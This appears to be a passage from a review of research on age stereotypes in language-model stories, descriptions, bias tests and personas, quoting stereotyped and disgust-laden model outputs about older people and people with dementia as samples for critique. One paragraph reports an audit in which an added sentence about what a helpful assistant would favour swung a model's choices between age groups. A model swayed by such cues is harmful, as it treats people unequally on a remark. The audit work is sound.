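In all three models, the protagonists most likely to solve their own problems are those whose prompts gave no age. Their median age is only seven years above that of the younger-adult protagonists, yet they solve the problem 10 to 12 points more often. Sojib and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. The difference may arise because the words "a younger adult" tend to produce a beginner of about 23, who has plenty to learn and perhaps a mentor. Some of the apparent effect of old age may therefore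 come from the prompt mentioning age at all.

### When help becomes control

People can accept help and still run their own lives. GPT-5's older protagonists get help from someone younger in 76% of their stories, but they solve the central problem in 47%, about as often as its younger protagonists do. Because these figures add up to 123%, both must happen in at least a fifth of the stories. In one, a grandson enlarges the text in his grandmother's transit app and teaches her the touchscreen gestures, which should give her more say over where she goes.

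In other stories the helper takes over. In one Gemini story, a daughter decides to renovate the house where her father has long lived, explaining, "It's for your safety, Dad." Gemini also wrote about an automated refrigerator that locks a drawer of protein for its owner's protection, and one of GPT-5's characters comes to feel like "a guest in her own life". These scenes fit the definition of benevolent ageism well, because the motive is kind and someone else decides for the older character. Sojib and colleagues contrast them with the mentor and the map, where the young person still makes the choice.

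All three examples come from stories about automated systems. The sample included 18 stories on that topic and only six on each of the others, so such scenes had more chances to appear there. The topic also lends itself to plots in which machines take charge, so these examples are a poor guide to how daughters treat their fathers in stories about debt or friendship.

A writer may also include a takeover to criticise it. The woman who feels like a guest has noticed what is happening to her, and a refrigerator that guards the protein sounds like satire. The quotations alone don't show whether these characters get their homes back by the end.

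The coder's figures don show how common such takeovers are, because the form had no question about who made the decisions. Whether the character solved the problem is a poor substitute for that question. A woman who chooses a good lawyer has kept control of her case, but a coder might well record that the lawyer solved it. A man who masters a tablet his son forced on him would probably count as having solved his own problem.

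### Success as a surprise

One of Llama's stories about career growth contains the sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change and explore new opportunities." The sentence portrays Margaret favorably, but the word "despite" implies that her eagerness is unexpected. Readers have to assume that people her age don't usually want change, which is why the sentence would sound strange if she were 34.

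Sojib and colleagues found other successes of this kind. A man in one of Gemini's stories learns photography, but only after a mention of "the familiar resistance that comes with age". In another, Arthur wins an "Innovation Lead" award, which the story contrasts with a retirement plaque. One of GPT-5's characters learns to present confidently "without apologizing for her age".

These stories can end happily and still rest on a stereotype. Presenting a character who learns photography at 70 as having overcome an obstacle implies that learning it is unusual for other people that age.

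One successful older hero may not be enough to weaken the stereotype, because people can set aside exceptions to a loose generalization. As *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains, "All boys play with trucks" is false as soon as one boy doesn't, but people can still accept "Boys play with trucks" because they take it to describe what is typical. "Older people resist new things" is a loose generalization of the same kind. A reader could admire the photographer, decide that he is unusual, and go on believing it.

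A reasonable defence of these stories is that fiction needs obstacles, and older workers do meet people who expect little of them. But it matters whether the low expectation comes from a character or the narrator. If Margaret's manager doubts her and turns out to be wrong, the obstacle is the manager's prejudice. In Llama's sentence, the doubt comes from the narrator, so no character is held responsible for it. The retirement plaque is harder to judge, because it could represent what Arthur's colleagues wrongly expect of him. Similarly, the woman who stops apologizing for her age might be standing up to an ageist office.

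Sojib and colleagues quote no comparable example about a younger character, such as a woman of 23 who wins over the board "despite her youth". If the younger-adult stories include such characters equally often, the pattern may reflect a general fondness for underdogs as much as a view of old age. The coder's form included a category for characters whom others underestimate because they are young, but the paper gives no results for it.

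### A story for an older adult, or about one?

If "for an older adult" refers to the reader rather than the main character, that may explain the plots as well as the main characters' ages. Someone writing a story about online banking for nervous beginners might sensibly make the main character a nervous beginner, add a patient grandson and have everything go well. The character's hesitation and the grandson's help would then come from the writer's wish to teach and reassure the reader.

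A prompt may also make the hero old to please an older reader. In *MIRRORSTORIES*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) had three models write 1,500 short stories that used a particular reader's name, age, gender, ethnic background and interests. The 26 judges gave these personalised stories an average of 4.22 out of 5, against 3.37 for generic ones. However, the judges were all students and the ages in the collection ran only from 10 to 60, so the result can't show what readers in their seventies enjoy.

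If the phrase does name the reader, the stereotype is about what older readers want. For a similar request, "Write a bedtime story for my daughter", *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) proposes that changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in the story when nobody has mentioned the child's interests. The same standard would suit older readers, since some of them would prefer a story about a bank robbery to one about learning to use online banking.

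Models also make assumptions about age when they write to older people. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had three models write 1,320 messages of about 50 words, urging Americans in four age groups to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The distinctive words in messages to younger groups related more to innovation and energy, and those in messages to older groups related more to tradition and experience. One message told men over 65 that clean energy would save them money for fishing trips.

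Islam also reports that messages to people over 65 contained the most words associated with warmth, such as "kind" and "caring". The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a separate set of 48 messages, only four for each combination of model and age group, and the detailed results show an even stronger association for people aged 45 to 64. Climate messages aren't stories, but they make it harder to dismiss the portrayals in the older-adult stories as a harmless misunderstanding about who the reader is. A direct test would compare "a story about an older adult who uses online banking" with "a story about online banking for older readers".

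Another objection is that the words "younger" and "older" produced protagonists with median ages of 23 and 72. People starting their working lives and people in retirement are bound to differ, for example in whether they have lost a husband or wife or have just moved away from their classmates. Protagonists of 35 and 62 might have led much more similar lives. The stories also contain too few people in midlife to show whether the portrayal changes gradually with age or shifts suddenly at retirement.

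This objection most weakens the findings about loss and past experience, since a longer life contains more of both. It is a weaker explanation for why older protagonists so rarely get help from friends their own age, or why a narrator finds Margaret's ambition surprising.

The prompts also give only the character's age group. A model may make that detail the point of the story, much as a human writer would if an editor asked for "a story about career growth for an older adult". If the prompt also included details such as a trade, a temper and a home town, the model might write a 70-year-old whose age hardly affects the plot.

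### The answers that the paper leaves out

Many of the missing counts may already exist. Sojib and colleagues publish the coder's full form, which included several questions that their paper doesn't analyse. The coder had to rate each protagonist's warmth and competence from 1 to 7, describe the character's relationship to technology, and mark the ending as positive, negative or ambivalent.

It also had to list any age stereotypes in the story. The choices for old age were decline or frailty, trouble with technology, wisdom, dwelling on the past, loneliness, and dependence. Those for youth were inexperience, ease with technology, and recklessness.

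The paper gives no frequencies for any of these tropes, including loneliness, because it uses only the answers about age, problem-solving and helpers. Sojib and colleagues conclude that stories about older adults "often ended positively", but they give no figure for that either.

Researchers could use the unused answers to test some of the paper's main claims. The ratings of warmth and competence would show whether older protagonists fit the "warm but not competent" pattern or Arthur scores well on both. Matching the endings with the stereotypes would give a rough count of stories that end happily despite containing a stereotype.

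Researchers would first need to split one category. The form groups nostalgia, dwelling on the past and resistance to change together, but the close reading depends on distinguishing them, because Arthur uses his past without resisting change. The coder's judgments may also reflect its own stereotypes. To check, researchers could change Arthur's age from 72 to 32 throughout the story, leave everything else the same, and see whether the coder judges him more competent.

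## Short descriptions of older people and of people with dementia

A widower in a story may be lonely because the model links old age with loneliness, or because the plot required a lonely character. To get short descriptions, researchers ask a model what a person of a certain age is like, or which of two people forgot a meeting. The answers have little plot, so they show more directly which traits the model links with age. They are also similar enough in form to compare by counting, so this research produces more quantitative results than close reading of stories does.

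### One request at nine ages

In February 2025, Hong and Choi gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, the prompt "Describe the personality of a [AGE]-year-old person." They collected 100 answers for each of nine ages, from 10 to 90 in steps of ten.

Before analysing the answers, Hong and Choi dropped sentences of three words or fewer, lines that only introduced a list, and the first and last sentence of every answer. Most of those first and last sentences did not describe the age in question. Their example is a caveat that personality "can vary widely among individuals, regardless of age". Removing such sentences makes the measurements cleaner, but someone using GPT-4o would have read them. The study therefore measures GPT-4o's generalizations without many of the warnings that came with them.

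The request also asks for a generalization. Seventy-year-olds don't share a personality, so the model could avoid stereotypes only by declining to describe one. Hong and Choi tried several prompts to find a neutral one, and theirs doesn't hint at any particular trait. But it gives the model only an age to work with, whereas a model writing a story can make its heroine 72 and then hardly mention her age. The results show which generalizations GPT-4o makes when asked for one, but not how often it makes them without being asked.

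### How a sentence gets a warmth score

Hong and Choi scored every sentence for warmth and competence with the formula they had fitted to sentences such as "These people are always friendly", whose adjectives came from lists that psychologists had already sorted. They fitted it with partial least squares regression, which finds the combinations of an embedding's numbers that rise and fall with a known quantity, here warmth or competence. The formula gives any new sentence a score between −1 and 1 on each scale. "They often display generosity", from a description of an older person, is an example of high warmth, and a sentence about stubborn habits is an example of low warmth.

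Average competence was highest at age 30 (0.402), stayed about level at 40 and 50, and fell steadily from 60 onwards. Average warmth was lowest at 10 and 20, peaked at 40 (0.242) and then fell slightly. Hong and Choi summarize this as higher warmth and lower competence for people aged 60 and over than for younger groups. The difference in competence appears in comparison with people aged 30 to 50, and the difference in warmth appears mainly in comparison with children and 20-year-olds, since GPT-4o's typical 40-year-old is at least as warm as its typical 80-year-old.

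Both sets of scores differed significantly across the nine ages (p < .001). The test shows only that the average scores aren't all equal, and with thousands of sentences even small differences would be statistically significant.

Some sentences scored low on competence even though few readers would think they describe incompetent people. One says that many older people "have learned not to take themselves too seriously", and another, about the middle-aged, mentions a desire for more stability. The scale seems to measure drive as well as skill, so part of the fall in scores after 60 may mean that GPT-4o describes older people as less ambitious, which is a different stereotype from incompetence.

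### Able but no longer assertive

Hong and Choi also counted words. They looked up the nouns and adjectives from each description in a dictionary that divides competence into ability (skill) and assertiveness (drive). The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Age in the prompt | Positive ability words | Positive assertiveness words | Negative ability words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 888 (6.1%) | 1,021 (7.0%) | 0 |
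| 30 | 1,120 (7.5%) | 1,049 (7.0%) | 1 |
| 50 | 1,561 (10.7%) | 890 (6.1%) | 8 |
| 70 | 1,381 (9.3%) | 524 (3.5%) | 55 |
| 90 | 1,218 (8.5%) | 398 (2.8%) | 111 |

In Hong and Choi's counts, GPT-4o used a larger share of ability words for people of 90 than for people of 30, while the share of assertiveness words fell by more than half. Hong and Choi write that positive ability words make up over 8% of the total at every age, but their counts put the share lower at 20 and 30, which makes the contrast with assertiveness sharper. The old person in these descriptions has "a wealth of knowledge and wisdom" and copes well with trouble, but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Arthur, the knowledgeable character in Gemini's stories, would fit this description.

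The decline came mostly from GPT-4o using fewer positive assertiveness words for older people. It didn't call 90-year-olds timid more often than 20-year-olds, with 135 negative assertiveness words at each age.

Negative ability words are rare at every age, as Hong and Choi point out, but they rise from 1 for 30-year-olds to 111 for 90-year-olds. That is an average of about one in each of the 100 descriptions of 90-year-olds, which a reader might not notice in an otherwise kind paragraph.

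The counts also have weaknesses. Descriptions of ten-year-olds scored high on negative morality partly because they often used "play", which the dictionary sometimes treats as a word for deceiving people. A word count also doesn't distinguish "ambitious" from "no longer ambitious". And Hong and Choi left out every word that appeared at more than six of the nine ages, because such words were probably stock phrases. If GPT-4o had called people of seven different ages "confident", the word would have been left out of the counts for all of them. This rule also removes what the ages have in common, so they may look more different than they would to someone reading the full answers.

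### Seventy, eighty and ninety

To see how similarly GPT-4o described different ages, Hong and Choi averaged the embeddings for each age and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

| Ages compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.58 |
| 30, 40 and 50 with one another | 0.21 to 0.53 |
| 60 with 70, 80 and 90 | 0.35 to 0.53 |
| 70, 80 and 90 with one another | 0.73 to 0.90 |

These scores are lower than expected for texts that all answer the same question, and some comparisons between the youngest ages and the others were negative, down to −0.67. This is probably because Hong and Choi first simplified the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the main differences between texts and normally subtracts their average first. If so, a score of 0.90 means that the descriptions of two ages differ from the average description in much the same way, not that 90%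 of their wording is the same.

Hong and Choi group 60 with the older ages. But by these numbers, 60 is only about as close to them as the ages in midlife are to one another, and in GPT-4o's descriptions, old age seems to begin at 70.

They interpret the high scores as a sign of stereotyping, because people tend to see members of other groups as all alike. One objection is that a difference in age matters more at some points in life than at others. A child of 10 and an adult of 20 have very different lives, while most people of 70 and 80 are retired. But 30 to 50 and 70 to 90 are both spans of 20 years, and health can change a great deal in the later one, so one might have expected GPT-4o to distinguish more between a person of 70 and one of 90.

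The published scores compare the average for one age with the average for another. They support the claim that GPT-4o describes the last decades of life as a single stage, but they can't show that it describes all 70-year-olds as alike. One could test that with the same data, by checking whether the 100 descriptions of a 70-year-old resemble one another more than the 100 descriptions of a 30-year-old do.

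### Who was forgetful?

A description can be one-sided without containing an error. Bias tests avoid this difficulty by asking questions that have a right answer. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias, including age. In one scene, the new members of a book club meet its two organizers, who are 78 and 22. The question is "Who was forgetful?", and the choices are the 78-year-old, the 22-year-old, and some version of "unknown".

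With only that much information, the right answer is "unknown". A second version of the scene adds that the 78-year-old greeted everyone eagerly while the 22-year-old held back, having forgotten some names. Now the right answer is the 22-year-old, and a model that still picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype instead of the text. Each version also comes with the opposite question, "Who was not forgetful?", which detects models that tend to choose the older person whatever the question.

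Dewan and colleagues put 824 ambiguous questions from BBQ to GPT-3.5. According to *BiasFreeBench* (2025), BBQ has 1,840 such questions about age, so they tested fewer than half. Parrish and colleagues wrote only 25 templates for age and produced the rest by swapping details. For example, a 28-year-old and a 62-year-old meet for drinks in one question, and a 29-year-old and a 64-year-old do so in another. How often each stereotype appears in GPT-3.5's answers therefore depends partly on how many versions of each scene BBQ contains.

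Dewan and colleagues put each question to GPT-3.5 ten times and analysed one of the replies. They chose the most central reply in the largest group if the replies fell into clear groups, and a random reply otherwise. GPT-3.5 answered in its own words, so its replies show more than a choice between three options would.

Forgetfulness appeared as a stereotype in 104 answers, of which 61 portrayed the older person negatively and 8 the younger one. Asked which of two men talking in a park had trouble remembering things, GPT-3.5 chose the older one and invented supporting details, saying that he kept pausing mid-sentence and that the younger man patiently prompted him. All 14 questions about hearing and mobility got a stereotyped answer. In one, a 70-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while the granddaughter asks for one at the front. GPT-3.5 said the 70-year-old was hearing impaired,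 although someone with poor hearing would be expected to sit nearer the front.

GPT-3.5's answers about work were more flattering to older people. None of the 56 answers with stereotypes about jobs portrayed older people negatively, and 46 of the 56 contained invented details. When a 28-year-old and a 62-year-old complained about their day over drinks and the question was who worked in tech, GPT-3.5 made the younger one Alex, a software engineer at a startup, and the older one Susan, an HR manager with over 20 years at her company. In other answers, older people were lawyers, financial analysts, project managers or marketing executives. When the question was about customer service, the younger person usually had that job, and the older one was retired or a manager.

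The "warm but not competent" stereotype wouldn't predict such good jobs. They fit a stereotype about careers, in which everyone rises steadily and then retires. No 62-year-old in the descriptions answers phones for a living or has just learned to program. One of the lawyers, a man of 64, has "recently retired" but has also spent the day coping with the pressures of managing a law firm. GPT-3.5 seems to have combined the two usual options, a senior job and retirement.

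### When the stereotype is true on average

Older people have more trouble hearing than younger people, so a critic could say that a model that guesses accordingly is using statistics sensibly, and that BBQ penalizes it for using a true fact. Parrish and colleagues anticipate this objection and accept that some of their stereotypes match real differences between groups, but they hold that the text of an ambiguous scene gives no grounds for assigning the trait to a particular person. They also had people check the questions before using them.

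Their reply works well for "Who was hearing impaired?", which asks for a fact about two people in a concert hall, but less well for questions that contain "probably", which they deliberately included to leave room for inference. One of these describes a speaker who gets frustrated with both her daughter and her grandmother, and asks, "Who probably has an okay memory?" GPT-4 answered that it was most likely the daughter, because memory tends to decline gradually with age. BBQ counts that answer as biased. A person forced to bet would probably also choose the daughter, and a test with three fixed choices has no option for giving that answer while saying it is a guess.

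Answers that refuse to choose can also contain stereotypes. Dewan and colleagues found passing stereotypes in 22 answers that picked neither person, such as the remark that older adults may find it harder to keep up with change. Another 191 answers explained why age was a poor guide and pointed to individual interests or beliefs instead. GPT-3.5 could evidently answer this kind of question well, but it didn't do so reliably.

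### Newer models on the same questions

GPT-3.5 was superseded long ago, so its answers are now mainly of historical interest. In a quick comparison by Dewan and colleagues, GPT-4 chose "can't be determined" for 83% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5. Part of that gain may have come from BBQ questions in the training data of later models, since BBQ has been public since 2021.

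Newer models can still lean towards the stereotype. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models 200 BBQ questions from each category. Their score for ambiguous questions runs from −1 to 1, with 0 the best, and is roughly the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that reverse it. A score of +0.20 means about 20 more stereotyped answers than reversed ones in every 100.

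They also varied the layout of the questions, which should not affect a model's answers about old people. The answer choices came in 11 formats, with letters, numbers, bullets or no labels, and the model gave its reasons either before or after its answer. Over these 22 combinations, with five runs of each, the age score of GLM 4.7 Flash, a fairly small open model, ranged from +0.04 to +0.20. The score of +0.20 was its most biased result on ambiguous questions in any of the nine categories.

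GLM 4.7 Flash leaned towards the stereotype in both its fairest and its most biased result, so the direction of the bias is probably real, but its size is much less certain. For a typical model-category pair, layout explained 61% of the variation in the ambiguous score. Dewan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions, so layout alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but a different layout might have made it look larger or smaller.

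The test's language matters as well as its layout. In *PBBQ* (2025), a bias test written for Persian, GPT-4o answered 91% of the ambiguous age questions correctly. It scored lower in only two of the other 15 categories, politics and social class. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered 39% of the age questions correctly, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the previous generation.

Real users also add their own remarks to questions. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, removed the "unknown" option from BBQ's questions on age and social class, so that models had to pick a person. On the age questions about positive traits, DeepSeek V3.2 picked one age group 47% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour old people, or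 people who weren't old. That group's share changed to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

This was an extreme case. Across all the models and both topics, an added cue moved the choices by an average of 17.7 percentage points. Some models also shifted against the cue. GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode did so in 73% of the cases where a cue had a significant effect. A user who asks such a model to think well of older people could make its choices less favorable to them.

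"Unknown" is the correct answer, so results obtained without that option can't show how often DeepSeek would stereotype anyone in the normal test. They do show that an even split is a poor guarantee of fairness, since a single remark can bias a model that seemed balanced. Tang and colleagues propose observing models in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a question, sometimes with one given a label such as "Older". If the unlabelled copy is less easily persuaded by a partner labelled "Older" than by others making the same argument, the model is treating people differently, regardless of its test answers.

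### Characters with dementia

*We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being* (Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes, 2025) studied 52 descriptions that the writing tool Sudowrite generated in October 2023. Sudowrite portrayed people with dementia as old, whereas GPT-3.5 portrayed old people as having memory loss.

Sudowrite is a writing tool for novelists that runs on language models from several sources. Its "describe" button turns a phrase into passages on sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, plus some metaphors. The researchers used four prompts: "I am a man with dementia", "I saw a man with dementia", and the same two with "woman". Each prompt produced 13 texts, and together the texts total 22,638 words. The researchers used the "I am" prompts to see how a character with dementia describes himself or herself, and the "I saw" prompts to see how an onlooker describes that character.

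Two of the researchers first looked for recurring themes. The team then used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how a text's wording distributes power and worth. They noted which qualities, actions and relationships each text gave to the person with dementia. One passage, for example, describes dementia as a thief that "steals the memory". This wording presents the man as someone the illness acts on, which spares him any blame for his condition but also makes him a passive victim.

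| Feature | Texts out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Frailty or old age | 32 |
| Memory loss | 27 |
| Decay or death | 24 |
| Loss of bodily control | 23 |
| A dark, foggy or colourless world | 19 |
| Loss of self | 19 |
| Likeness to a child | 10 |

None of the prompts mentioned age, yet frailty or old age turned up more often than memory loss, the best-known symptom of dementia. The characters lie in bed, sit in wheelchairs or cower in corners. Most people with dementia are old, so an old character is a reasonable guess, but about 9% of cases occur before 65. Putland and colleagues found hardly any younger characters or people in the early stages, who might still be driving or working.

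The characters are often described as barely alive. They rot from the inside, smell like corpses, or are "as cold and dead as the grave". Their eyes are described as empty windows, and one man is "a shell of his former self". Putland and colleagues connect this to the idea of dementia as a living death, in which the person has gone and only the body remains. The paper's title comes from a line in which onlookers stop recognizing a woman as a human being. Other people feel sick at a character's smell or don't want to hold the character's hand.

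These descriptions show disgust, whereas GPT-4o's are kindly but condescending. Disgust is far from benevolent ageism and closer to the contempt that the stereotype content model links with groups judged neither warm nor competent. A few passages are friendlier. In one, a woman's eyes light up when she sees the narrator, and she gently shakes hands.

The illness matters more than anything else about these characters, including their sex, but the texts show men and women failing in different ways. One man is "a strong man defeated", who has lost his muscles and aged too early. Women are shown failing to be beautiful. One says, "My body is old, there is nothing pretty about it anymore", and the texts describe women's nakedness more often than men's.

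The characters' social roles are more conventional. One man remembers being a successful businessman in a suit, but no woman, whether she has dementia or looks after somebody who does, has a past or present job. Women are wives, mothers and daughters. Wives feed their husbands and daughters rub lotion into their mothers' hands, but no son or husband does any practical caring. Women are likened to children 12 times and men 7 times, and four of the comparisons for men concern only their baby-like skin. Only men have weapons. One holds a gun, and another, "as tall as a tree" and covered in blood, arrives with a sword and says he has come to kill the narrator.

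The swordsman seems to belong in a fantasy novel, so these texts may not show how Sudowrite usually portrays dementia. Sudowrite's button always prompts for smell and taste, and a description of how a sick person smells is likely to be unpleasant. The researchers also had no comparison texts. If Sudowrite had described "a man with arthritis" or simply "a man" in the same gothic style, much of the decay would reflect the tool's general style more than its portrayal of dementia. Thirteen more texts for each of those prompts would have helped considerably to settle this.

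The study has other, smaller limits. The prompts were only about six words long, though Sudowrite works better with longer ones. Some output was nonsense ("it was the leash in a comet's beard"), and the researchers had to judge which odd phrases deserved interpretation. Putland and colleagues acknowledge that the findings about men and women rest on a handful of passages each. They also note that they wrote the article in 2023 and that some of it was out of date by the time it appeared. We can't safely assume that a current model still writes about rotting flesh. It would be more interesting, and easy, to test whether it still describes nearly everyone with dementia as old, frail and jobless.

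### What counting, questions and close reading pick up

In one Sudowrite text, a woman sits in a chair and eats her food "like a good girl", though nobody tells her to. She has adopted other people's way of talking about her, which Putland and colleagues connect with the pressure on women to seem pleasant and undemanding. A word count would probably record "good" as a positive word, and BBQ would not pick up the line because it contains only the questions its creators thought of. A reader is needed to notice that a grown woman is praising herself as if she were a child, and another reader might reasonably think that this interpretation reads too much into one line.

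A single GPT-4o description of a 90-year-old might seem sensible and rather kind, and few readers would notice that it leaves out ambition. The fall in assertiveness words from 7.0% to 2.8% is visible only when someone counts them across hundreds of texts. The counts also need interpretation, because the competence score alone suggested a general decline, while separate counts showed that praise for ability had held up.

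Of these methods, only question tests can show that a model's answer is wrong, because the correct answer is "unknown" and a model may instead choose "the 78-year-old". But their scope is narrow. BBQ contains stereotypes documented as harmful, so it is poorly suited to detecting flattering ones like the wise elder. It also detects a link between age and forgetfulness only when the question mentions forgetfulness, whereas a model may bring it up unprompted in a story or description.

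None of the three teams applied all these methods to the same texts. Dewan and colleagues came closest by taking their questions from a test and then having people read the answers. Automatic scoring that recorded only which person GPT-3.5 chose would have counted the man in the park as one wrong answer and left out the pauses and the patient young friend that GPT-3.5 invented for him.

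## The ages given to personas and job applicants

A persona usually states its age as a number, so researchers don't need an LLM coder to estimate it. These ages also matter more directly than ages in stories, because companies and survey researchers may base decisions on how a set of personas responds.

Suppose a bank wants to know what share of a town's adults would object to closing its branch there, and has a model answer as 450 invented residents. A fifth of the town's adults are 65 or over, and 70% of them would object, compared with 30% of younger adults. The true figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. If only one of the 450 personas is 65 or over, the simulated survey gives about 30%, even if the model answers correctly for every persona. The error of about 8 points is the 40-point difference in opinion between the age groups multiplied by the missing share of older people, about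 0.2. There would be no such error on a question where the age groups agree.

A design team that tests a bank's new app from the perspective of a 31-year-old designer from Chicago probably won't ask whether customers can enlarge the text, or what happens to someone who has always paid bills at the counter. A statistician can't correct for these omissions afterward, because a product test doesn't produce a percentage to adjust.

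### Guessing an age from a personality test

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, had five models from 2024 invent people to match the results of a personality test. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a talkative person?" and "Would being in debt worry you?" For each of 826 sets of answers, the model had to write a realistic biography and fill in a form with the person's age, gender, occupation and other details. Each model did this ten times per set, producing 8,260 personas.

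The personas' average ages ranged from about 28 to 32, close to the median of 30 for protagonists in stories whose prompts gave no age. Most personas lived in big American cities and worked in fields that require a good education, such as finance, engineering, design and research.

If no personas were under 18, an average age of 30 would still allow up to 29% of them to be 60, if all the others were 18. That distribution is very unlikely, but Amidei and colleagues left out the detailed results on age for lack of space, so their paper doesn't show how rare older personas were.

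Another limitation is that the answers came from GPT-4o, not from people. An earlier project had it simulate them, based on a group of university students in Spain with a mean age of about 19. A critic could therefore say that the models were given young people's answers and reasonably described young people.

The results don't fit that explanation very well. The models made the personas about ten years older than the students, so if they were working out ages from the answers, they did so inaccurately. Amidei and colleagues also altered some answers to give every person the highest possible score for neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) or, in another version, for psychoticism (a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour). A person with the highest psychoticism score would try dangerous drugs and thinks marriage should be done away with. Ages changed little in either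 version, even though the psychoticism answers raised the share of GPT-4o's personas who were non-binary from 29% to 89%.

The paper prints seven profiles based on one set of answers, though two use altered versions of that set. The people profiled include a freelance writer, a marketing manager, a software engineer and an accountant, and all seven are between 29 and 34. The models seem to have given an age of about 30 whatever the answers were. However, each alteration changed at most six of the 24 answers, and the rest still came from simulated students.

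The study includes a control that might have helped explain the ages, but the researchers report no ages for it. They generated 826 questionnaires at random, keeping only the overall share of people who said yes to each question, and used them to show that the original answers, unlike the random ones, formed coherent personalities. Ages for the random questionnaires would have settled only part of the question, because the random answers kept the simulated students' averages. A better test would use answers from people in their seventies. If the models still described 30-year-olds, the simulated students couldn't be the reason. Amidei and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with answers from real people.

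### One persona in 450

*Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the spread of ages in 450 personas written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The personas were of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. A third of the prompts asked for men, a third for women, and a third left gender open. The results describe an older model.

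The youngest persona was 17 and the oldest 67. The median age was 35 and the mean 37. Only one of the 450 was 65 or over, which is the share used in the bank example. Survey researchers normally correct for a shortage of older respondents by giving more weight to the ones they have. Here, the 67-year-old would have to be counted about 112 times to represent a fifth of the population, and all the data on people 65 or over would come from that one invented person.

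GPT-4 gave 11 personas the occupation "Retired", so at least ten of them had stopped working before 65. Some may have been military veterans, a group that one of the outside experts mentioned. But GPT-4 was apparently more likely to write about a retired person than an old one.

The personas' ages vary more than those in the generated stories, where people in midlife hardly appeared. Salminen and colleagues had enough personas aged 45 to 54 and 55 to 64 to compare their addictions with those of younger groups. Their method may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 returned almost the same persona each time they repeated a prompt, so they asked it for lists of 30 short profiles and then had it expand each one into a full description. When writing a list, a model can follow a 28-year-old and a 31-year-old with a 52-year-old for variety. In the story study, the model received each request separately,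 without the earlier stories in which it had already written the same young woman many times.

The right ages may also depend on the subject. The users of a dating app for students, for example, should be younger than the general population. Salminen and colleagues had no figures on the real ages of people with these addictions, and they say that without them they can't tell whether GPT-4's links between age and addiction are correct. As one might guess, social media addiction was most common among the personas aged 18 to 24, and alcohol and gambling addiction among those aged 55 to 64. Still, older people drink and gamble too, and one persona over 64 out of 450 is very few.

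Salminen and colleagues call this a "youth bias" and suggest it comes from training data with too many young people in it. As support, they cite a study of face recognition, which is weak evidence about text.

The people who read the personas liked them. Four of the researchers rated the full set, and five outside professionals with public health experience rated a sample of 30 without knowing that a computer had written them. The outside professionals gave the personas an average rating of 2.98 for how stereotypical they were, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was higher than the researchers' rating but below the midpoint. The ratings didn't vary significantly with the persona's age.

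These ratings are compatible with the youth bias because the raters judged one persona at a time, and they couldn't tell from the profile of a 34-year-old teacher that the other 449 included almost nobody over 64. The outside experts were even less likely to notice, because they read only 30 personas, chosen to balance gender and addiction, and the chance that the 67-year-old was among them was about 1 in 15.

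### Older and quieter

A design team could correct the numbers by asking for more people over 65, but it would then rely on how the model portrays them. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas to see whether invented people could be useful in that field. Each persona had an age, a gender, a job and three short remarks. One was a 24-year-old graphic designer who always carries a sketchbook. A later version of GPT-4 then filled in personality questionnaires for every persona.

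The table shows how strongly each trait was linked to age, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative number means older people score lower. The last column gives figures from earlier studies of real people.

| Trait | Link with age in GPT-4's personas | Link with age in people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Sensation seeking | −0.48 | −0.34 |
| Neuroticism | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Psychopathy | −0.27 | −0.19 |
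| Extraversion | −0.28 | 0.00 |

For the top four traits, the link in GPT-4's answers was in the right direction but stronger than it is in people. The difference may come from averaging rather than from exaggeration by GPT-4. De Winter and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each questionnaire ten times per persona and averaged the results, which removes much of the random variation. People usually fill in a questionnaire once, and their careless or inconsistent answers make every link look weaker.

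GPT-4's older personas were less outgoing than its younger ones, although the earlier research found that older people are about as outgoing as younger people. This difference is harder to explain, because averaging can't create a link between age and extraversion where there isn't one.

The older personas' quietness may come from their profiles more than from their age itself. In another set, for which the researchers requested realistic personas, GPT-4 described Henry Davis, a 54-year-old physics teacher. He is patient, good at explaining difficult ideas, and an introvert who likes to spend his time reading or gardening. A model given this profile should score Henry low on extraversion, even if he were 24. If GPT-4 tends to write gardening into older people's profiles and parties into younger people's, the older personas will score lower on extraversion. Researchers could test this by swapping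 the ages between profiles and having GPT-4 answer the questionnaire again.

A travel company that surveyed these personas would get answers mostly from older characters who are cautious and rather solitary, and it might conclude that people over 60 don't want group holidays.

### The right ages and the wrong opinions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, didn't let the models choose ages. They drew 1,000 people for each American state from census data, with realistic combinations of age, sex and race. Then they let models fill in the rest of each profile to different degrees, so that they could compare four kinds of persona:

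| Persona | What the language model added |
|---|---|
| Census details only | Nothing |
| Objective details | Education, income, occupation and similar facts, where possible from fixed categories |
| Subjective details | Politics, leisure interests and other personal matters as well |
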